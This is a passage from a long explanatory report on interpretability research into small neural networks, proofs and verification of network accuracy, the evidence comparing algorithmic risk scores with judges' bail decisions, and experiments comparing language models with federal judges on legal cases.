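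The network can therefore make a mistake only when the two numbers are almost equal. For instance, if *a*₀ is 1.0005 and *a*₁ is 1, the pair 1 and 1.0002 gives a difference of 1.0005 − 1.0002. This is positive even though *x*₁ is larger, so the network picks the wrong position.

If someone plots every pair as a point on a plane, the wrong answers fill two thin wedges next to the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radians, out of 2π radians in a full circle. Random bell-curve pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate is

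(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of pairs to be as precise, and would not by itself have shown why the errors happen. Someone who knows why they happen can set aside near-ties and check them another way, as a hospital could do with blurred scans.

The explanation relies on the signs of the ten weights and on whether each of the four weights in *A* is larger or smaller than 1, for 14 bits. Knowing which coefficient is larger in four of the regions adds 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, equivalent to a chance of about one in a trillion. ARC did not measure how much selection training applied, but thinks this total plausibly matches it, since training probably had to push the coefficients together.

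ARC then used what it had learned to write a better network by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and the other holds ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). The difference between the scores is then 2(*x*₀ − *x*₁), which always has the right sign, so the network is right on every pair except exact ties.

The 32-weight network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon produces far too much surprise to count as understanding. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimate roughly matches the result from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand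 is right 99.99 per cent of the time, making 1 error in 10,000 instead of 150.

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others work with the largest number excluding one recent number.

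One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn, find the maximum of the rest, and take the smallest of these maxima. This works because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out. With 4, 9 and 7, the maxima are 9, 7 and 9, so the second-largest number is 7. ARC built a network with 22 neurons that does this for all ten positions in a list and is right 99 per cent of the time.

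That did not explain the trained network, because most of its other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for the same analysis, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. ARC also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, which grew as it moved on to more complicated neurons, so it could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of handmade version | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
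|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The handmade networks are direct evidence that people can use an understanding of a learned system to build a more accurate one. The evidence is strongest for the two smaller networks. The handmade network for ten numbers has more neurons than the trained one, with room for 726 weights instead of 432, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

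These networks also perform only toy tasks. Any programmer can write a short program that always finds the second-largest number, so ARC knew exactly what a better network should do. Nobody has a complete rule for recognising disease in a scan. Engineers who fully understood a diagnostic network could remove a part that responded to the scanner's mark, but they might not know what should replace a part that was mediocre at spotting tumours.

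ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average across versions of the network with random noise added to the weights.

Nobody appears to have met this challenge yet. Two readers who tried it described the behaviour of more neurons, and one of them found a way to treat much of the network as a series of simple linear steps, but neither posted the estimate ARC had asked for. Later in 2026, ARC announced a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. It chose untrained networks with random weights because, ARC said, designing good estimates for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

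### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of networks to prove a minimum for the networks' accuracy, instead of relying on an estimate that could be wrong. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was trained from a different random start, and on average they were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

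A transformer assigns a weight, called attention, to each item in its input. These networks gave each number about 3.44 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copied the number that received the most. A 63 therefore got about 3.44³, or 41, times as much attention as a 60.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a score from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that the score can never be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a proven minimum for its accuracy.

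Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for such proofs. The simplest tries all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs and requires no understanding. The others use the explanation to skip most of this work, and use worst-case estimates for anything the explanation leaves out. One relies on a proof that if a network is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them, so the program has to check only the simple lists.

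| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify how the parts combine | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computing than the first and still proves most of the accuracy. This is one thing that understanding adds to testing. With longer lists or larger numbers, trying every input would soon become impossible, but a shorter proof might still be practical.

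The third strategy proves much less because the explanation is only approximately true. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, and that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the weights. But a proof also has to account for everything else in the weights. Gross and colleagues simplified each of four tables of weights that the network multiplies together and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

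Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100, or 10. Someone who can't show that they are independent has to allow for a total of 100. With 10,000 errors, the typical total is 100 and the worst is 10,000. Later layers of a network can also magnify errors from earlier ones, which increases the worst-case total further.

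Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, people might understand the main mechanism of a large network quite well and still be unable to prove much about it. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical ones, but the result would be an estimate like ARC's, not a guarantee.

### Two explanations of the same network

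Proofs can also reveal gaps in explanations that sound complete. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Several researchers have trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the equivalent single shuffle, and two teams published different explanations of how the networks do it.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks turn each of the two shuffles into a matrix, or table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the networks sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to the third place, and use the classes to narrow down the answer.

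Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 of these networks and tried to turn the explanations into proofs of accuracy. The explanation based on classes guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0 per cent for every network. The explanation based on matrices left out how the networks carried out the multiplication, and it gave no useful guarantee either.

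They then found a pattern that both teams had missed and used it to develop a third explanation, which combined parts of the other two. With this explanation, they proved that 45 of the 100 networks were at least 95 per cent accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of shuffles.

Stander's team had tested its explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that they knew the explanation did not fit, and the results again seemed to support it. Reasonable-looking experiments can therefore seem to support a wrong explanation, so a few supportive results are not enough reason to rely on an explanation of a medical or financial system.

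A failed proof is weaker evidence, because its writers may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Both earlier explanations were also partly right, since all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the patterns in their weights that the two teams had described.

Even the new explanation provided no guarantee for about half of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these did not work as the explanation described, although all 100 had the same design and task and differed only in their random starting weights. If a hospital retrains its diagnostic software, its engineers can't assume that their explanation of the old version applies to the new one.

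### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can prove properties of a network without an explanation of how it works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard problem. A program called a verifier takes a network, a condition that the inputs must meet and a description of unsafe outputs, then determines whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output. For example, a bank could check whether raising an applicant's income, with everything else the same, can ever lower their credit score.

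A verifier can answer such questions exactly for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, but this is often too slow, so verifiers usually calculate a range that the output must lie in. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron would calculate a range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but too wide, so the verifier might be unable to certify a safe network.

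A certificate is only as good as the specification, and some rules have followed their specifications exactly and still done harm in real use.

The certificate also covers only the inputs that somebody specified. Gross and colleagues point out that most verification of neural networks proves local robustness, which concerns small changes to particular inputs. For example, a verifier might prove that a diagnosis stays the same if no pixel in a certain scan changes by more than 1 per cent. The proof would not cover a badly blurred version of that scan or the next patient's scan.

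Finally, the arithmetic in the proof has to match the computer's. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, which could change the answer when two scores are nearly tied. Gross and colleagues deal with this difference in a separate part of their proof, while Wu and colleagues leave it out.

Researchers often try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces that behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix the rest of the network at constant values and check that the circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used verifiers to check such explanations and found that tiny changes to those inputs could break the match.

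The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and gives both the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount, for any input within a certain distance of the examples. A second check lets the parts of the network outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in a given range, instead of fixing them at one set of constants. On image-recognition networks, this produced circuits with much stronger guarantees than the usual methods did.

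Hadad and colleagues also looked for unnecessary parts. Suppose one part of a circuit adds 5 to the result and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the answer, so both seem essential, but removing both changes nothing. The researchers define several grades of minimal circuit, and the stricter ones rule out such pairs.

These guarantees show that a circuit behaves like the whole network within the chosen range. Researchers still have to find out how the circuit works, but they can at least be sure they are studying a part that matters.

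### Failures too rare to sample

A hospital that has seen no dangerous mistakes in *n* scans can only rule out rates above about 3/*n*. An understanding of the network might let it go further. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of a failure that happens only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the chance of failure is

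10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, while waiting to see the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸. But the failure rate estimated from the separate measurements is valid only if the conditions are independent. If something caused all three at once, the rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that using a network's structure can be more efficient than sampling in some real calculations. They studied simple networks with random weights. They calculated the average, spread and more detailed statistics of each layer's values from those of the previous layer, instead of running inputs through the network.

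The simplest case is a single neuron that applies ReLU to a random number from a standard bell curve. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who didn't know this formula would need about 3,400 random numbers to estimate the average with a typical error of 0.01.

The best versions of the method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four such layers. They also worked well for rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of a network, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Most samples of 5,695 runs would not contain an event that rare.

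Developers could in principle train a network to reduce such an estimate. The network might then learn to avoid a disaster that never happened during training, which ordinary training can't reliably do.

So far, though, the method works well only on random networks. Even there, its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for. *Low probability estimation*, by Jacob Hilton of ARC, describes experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internal structure did better than plain random sampling, but worse than methods that treated the models as opaque and searched for the inputs most likely to cause the rare output.

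### How far the largest models are from this standard

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's new executive director, applies the same kind of test to a large model. It is easy to measure how many randomly generated maths problems OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. ARC could make this kind of prediction for its 10-weight network, but could not make it well for its 432-weight one. A model with a trillion weights is more than two billion times larger than the 432-weight network.

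In *AlgZoo*, ARC says that researchers will probably need to be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights easily before they can fully understand language models with billions. It thinks that people who hope for full understanding have spent too little time on slightly complicated networks and too much on partial explanations of enormous ones.

ARC's director thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. But the director also thinks finding these explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC succeeds, people could predict when distribution shift would make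 a model less accurate.

Even a complete explanation might not let people understand the model in the ordinary sense. ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A program would use it to calculate how often the network fails. A hospital could decide from that figure whether to rely on its software, but its doctors still could not tell a patient how the software reached a diagnosis.

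One researcher at ARC, giving a personal view, wrote in 2026 that the group's plan still lacked ways to identify structure as training creates it and to handle real-world inputs. For the first, the group did not yet have any non-trivial example that it fully understood.

The same researcher thinks the finished weights may not be enough to understand a network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in this way, people could understand the network only by watching its training, which a hospital that bought a finished system could not do.

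Other researchers are more pragmatic and think partial understanding is worth having wherever it helps with a practical problem. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), by a large group of researchers, describes the field's purpose as achieving concrete scientific and engineering goals. ARC's director agrees that less ambitious work can help developers detect dangerous behaviour and improve training, but warns that they may not have a good way to fix the problems they find.

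For ordinary systems, the pragmatic approach may often be enough. If researchers find that a diagnostic network relies on a scanner's mark, the hospital can retrain it on scans without the mark, even though nobody can explain the rest of the network. But the network may still have other faults that researchers haven't found.

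## Risk scores and judges in criminal courts

Many American judges see a risk score when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial or what sentence to give after a conviction. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or offend again. Courts are a useful place to test whether a fully understood algorithm is more reliable than human judgement, because many of these scores are short formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most scores in use are based on old statistical methods. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

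The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known formula, turns nine facts, such as age and previous convictions, into points. Its designers appear to have fitted the weights to data with logistic regression and then rounded them to make scoring easier. The formula does not use race or sex.

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare judges without worrying that some get harder cases. Courts also record whether defendants later turn up for their hearings. Police records, however, miss many crimes, and how many they miss depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area.

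### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a score's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collected figures from several systematic reviews. For six pretrial scores, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine scores that courts use in sentencing, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and the range was wider in smaller studies. In an older review of 68 studies, the average AUC was 0.66 for crime in general and 0.72 for violent crime.

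These scores are clearly better than guessing, but not by a huge amount. With an AUC of 0.7, the score puts about three in ten pairs of people in the wrong order.

The share of correct predictions would be a worse measure than AUC. If only 5 per cent of defendants commit a violent crime, someone who predicts that nobody will is right 95 per cent of the time. But AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, and few studies also report calibration.

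### Two obstacles to comparing scores with judges

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused someone a loan officer had accepted, but there was no loan to check when the software would have accepted someone the officer had refused.

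Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants with similar records. She releases 60, and 12 miss their court dates. If the 40 she jailed would have missed court at the same rate, eight of them would have done so. But she may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo, so the real number could be anything from 0 to 40.

Comparison with a lenient judge in the same court can narrow this range. Suppose he sees 100 defendants, releases 90 and finds that 18 miss court. If all 100 had gone free, between 18 and 28 would have missed court. Because cases are assigned at random, the strict judge's 100 defendants should be much like his. Twelve of the people she released missed court, so between 6 and 16 of the 40 she jailed (15 to 40 per cent) would have missed it too.

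The other obstacle is that judges may have aims that the score ignores. A judge who releases a high-risk teenager may have underestimated the risk, or may have judged it correctly and thought jail would be worse. In sentencing, judges also have to consider punishment and deterrence, so a long sentence is weak evidence that the judge thought the person was likely to reoffend. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law often allows judges to consider only how the defendant might behave before trial.

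### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained an algorithm on New York City bail records and used differences in judges' leniency to deal with the missing outcomes. In the example, they could take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and have the algorithm pick the 30 riskiest to jail. That leaves 60 people free, as many as the strict judge released, and all 60 have recorded outcomes. If fewer than 12 of them missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

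In these simulations, the algorithm reduced crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges drew the extra people they jailed from the whole range of risk, rather than only from the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people harshly if the charge was serious.

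This is good evidence that an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, but the gain can't have come from people understanding the algorithm, which was a long sequence of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Nobody could have worked through it by hand in a courtroom. The study did not test whether a short formula would have done as well.

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, analysed the same court records and reached a more mixed conclusion. He pointed out that Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges' decisions, which meant assuming that all judges had the same aims, that these aims did not vary between defendants, and that no judge had better private information than the rest. Rambachan instead tested each judge separately and asked whether any plausible aims or private information could justify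 her decisions.

The strict judge can illustrate the test. At most 40 per cent of the people she jailed would have missed court. If she also released some defendants with worse records, and half of them missed court, she released riskier people than she jailed. Nothing she noticed in the courtroom can justify this, unless the worse records themselves made her want to be more lenient. Rambachan therefore had to assume that some facts, such as previous missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of risk but not her aims.

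Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report results for the 25 judges with the most cases, who decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Between five and eight judges failed the test, depending on which facts the researchers allowed to affect the judges' aims. When they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 16 failed. These figures are minimums because the test cannot detect every mistake. But a judge could also fail unfairly if she cared about something the records left out, such as a defendant's family.

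The largest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Judges distinguished too little between the safest and the riskiest people. In the middle of the range, every judge's decisions passed the test.

Rambachan compared partial with full automation of the mistaken judges' decisions, measuring results by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing in the worst case that the data allowed. Automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk never made this measure worse and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Automating all of them could make it up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weight given to unnecessary jailing. One plausible reason is that judges know something useful about medium-risk cases that the records don't contain.

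Rambachan's algorithm also combined complex models, so it provides no better evidence about readable models. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the results may not hold for bail decisions now.

### A trial with a readable formula

The PSA comes closer to the kind of system the claim describes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge could release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit as bail. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation.

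Random selection also solved the problem of missing outcomes for this comparison, because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. Suppose that in every 100 cases the judge releases 60 such people without the score and 63 with it. Then three fewer people per 100 cases face unnecessary bail with the score, although the total number who face it is unknown.

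Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rates, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in about 75 per cent when it was available, so it changed some decisions but apparently didn't improve them overall. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show the score would have reduced errors about new crimes by only about one percentage point.

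Recommendations have had larger effects elsewhere. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in borderline cases. This shows that judges can respond strongly to advice, but it does not show that the advice makes their decisions more accurate.

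Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. Unnecessary bail would have been more common than under the judge's decisions, and this was especially clear for people who were not white. The overall error rate for new violent crimes would also have been significantly higher. The researchers found no clear difference in how often each approach would release people who went on to cause trouble.

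Much of this result could come from the county's threshold for recommending cash bail, since a harsher system will look worse on this measure however well it predicts. Among cases in which the judge did not see the score, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36.5 per cent of people, while the judge set it for 25.2 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of people in the trial committed a new violent crime. If roughly the same share would have done so without bail, then even with a perfect ranking of defendants, the PSA would recommend unnecessary bail for at least 31.5 per cent of them, compared with a minimum of about 20 per cent for the judge.

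The trial results are also provisional. They cover about 40 per cent of the enrolled cases, all in one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to demonstrate their method.

### The judges who improve on the algorithm

If judges can overrule a score, the result depends on how well they choose when to overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges had used a pretrial risk score for years. For each judge, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the court had released the same number of people but chosen those with the lowest scores. Keeping the release rate the same ensures that a judge does not look worse than the algorithm just for being lenient.

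On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 per cent, only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, but the two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they considered mostly added noise. The better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that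 they noticed things that mattered.

Court records and a survey gave some idea of how the weaker judges differed from the better ones. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In the survey, they rated race as far more important to their decisions than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but did not differ noticeably in age, politics or experience.

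Few judges beat the algorithm, so the evidence on what makes a good judge is only suggestive. It does show that some people can solve Meehl's broken-leg problem, and that a court can't identify them by experience alone.

### A consistent score in an inconsistent court

Noise is a problem in criminal courts too. Mullainathan, who worked on the New York study, later described a justice system in which similar defendants fare very differently with different judges, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges' reasoning can still be simple. In an experiment cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants.

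A consistent risk score does not automatically make a court consistent, because judges can depart from it, and how much they follow it can change over time. The judge in Wisconsin decided against the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research showing that a sentencing score in Virginia lost influence over time, and that judges tended to depart from it in ways that meant longer sentences for black defendants.

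A score that treats identical records identically can also have different error rates for different groups. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in group A would reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A score labels 50 people in group A and 25 in group B as high risk, and 60 per cent of those labelled in each group would reoffend. The score therefore identifies three-quarters of future reoffenders in both groups. But it also labels as high risk 20 of the 60 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 33 per cent, compared with 10 of the 80 in group B, or 12.5 per cent. Except in unusual cases, no score can equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Anyone can check this arithmetic for a readable formula, but understanding the formula doesn't settle which rates a court should equalise.

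### Why a readable score did not automatically win

The studies in New York and the mid-Atlantic city compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, and the algorithm usually did better. In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA at the county's own, harsher cut-off, and the PSA did worse on unnecessary bail. These findings are compatible, because the Wisconsin trial doesn't show whether the PSA is better or worse than a judge at ranking people by risk. To test that, researchers would have to move the cut-off until both set cash bail equally often.

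The recommendations were harsh even though the formulas were readable. The county set the cut-off as a matter of policy, using a second formula that combined the PSA's risk scores with local resources and the county's tolerance for risk. People could have understood both formulas perfectly and still disagreed about how many harmless people should face bail to prevent one missed court date. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release.

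A judge may also know facts that the formula lacks, such as that a defendant has just lost his home, and understanding the PSA does not supply them. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out. Judges would need to know which facts it already includes, but they could learn this from a list of inputs without understanding how the algorithm combines them.

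None of these researchers tested whether people who had studied a formula could predict where it would fail, or could repair it more successfully. If a county found its recommendations too harsh, it could raise the cut-off and use old cases to work out whose recommendation would change. Officials could do this even with an opaque score by running it again, though a readable formula would also let them see why each recommendation changed.

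## Systems nobody fully understands, compared with people

Opaque systems already do some of the same jobs as people, and researchers have compared a few of them with judges, radiologists and drivers. The results show how reliable a system can be without anyone fully understanding it.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Two judges almost never decide the same case separately, so researchers who want to compare judges have to arrange it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. The four versions of the file varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the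 same point.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the 31 judges. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

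They then ran a second comparison, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), with the newer GPT-5. It repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an invented car accident case. The case had eight versions, which differed in where the court was, which state the accident happened in and which party was more sympathetic. In half of them the court was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the others it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

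GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine's report on the study, also lists the results for other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
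| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The choice of model clearly matters. GPT-4.1 did no better than the judges, and OpenAI had released it only four months before GPT-5.

Some of the judges' errors may come from a shared bias rather than random disagreement, even though their score of 52 per cent is close to what guessing between two states would produce. The researchers' own summary of the experiment, published in Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, reports that judges in South Dakota tended to follow the Wyoming rule instead. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one, so she would score 50 per cent without any randomness in her decisions.

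In the published article, Klerman and Spamann (2024), judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under Wyoming's fixed rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's looser standard. This is weak evidence that fixed rules guide judges better. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed French account of the GPT-5 study, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The judges might also have preferred the law of the place of the accident, which was the right answer only in Wyoming.

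This time, sympathy had no detectable effect on the decisions of either the judges or GPT-5, so the earlier finding that it sways judges may not extend to ordinary civil cases.

### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but some departures are good judgement. A by-law that bans vehicles from a park should probably not keep out an ambulance. Posner and Saran accept this. Computertrends quotes them as saying that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision.

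University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner returned to the point. Law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, warns of "discretion flattening". This risk exists even if the AI is not wrong, because judges routinely decide questions that have no single legal answer.

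This objection works better for South Dakota than for Wyoming. Under a standard like "most significant relationship", judges have to weigh the circumstances, so a judge who reached a different answer from the researchers may have been using the discretion the law gave her. The Wyoming rule gave judges little discretion, yet nearly a quarter of the decisions there departed from it. If the judges were correcting an injustice, it is also odd that their decisions did not depend on which party they had reason to sympathise with. Klerman and Spamann did find a slight preference for plaintiffs in both courts, which could reflect a view about who deserves compensation or just bias.

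Discretion also makes treatment less equal. If one judge makes an exception to a rule and a colleague does not, two people with identical cases get different results, even if both judges have good reasons.

Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on only eight versions of one case, however many times they ran it. The 3/*n* bound on failures after a clean record applies only to cases like those in the test, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of how GPT-5 would handle disputed facts, dishonest witnesses or conflicting laws. Federal judges also normally have clerks to research a technical point like the one in this case. And because Klerman and Spamann published their experiment before OpenAI released GPT-5, the case and its answer may have been in the model's training data.

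*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Sentencing has no correct answer to look up, so the researchers reasonably measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. But if all the judges were too harsh, a model that was equally harsh would look accurate.

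Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. He thinks the same problem exists with human judges, whose published opinions give the official reasons for a decision but not always the real ones. Models learn law largely from those opinions, which may be why they behave like students.

### How consistently language models grade

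Much more evidence on consistency comes from grading. Companies and researchers now use language models to grade essays, summaries and other models' answers, and having a model grade the same thing again costs very little.

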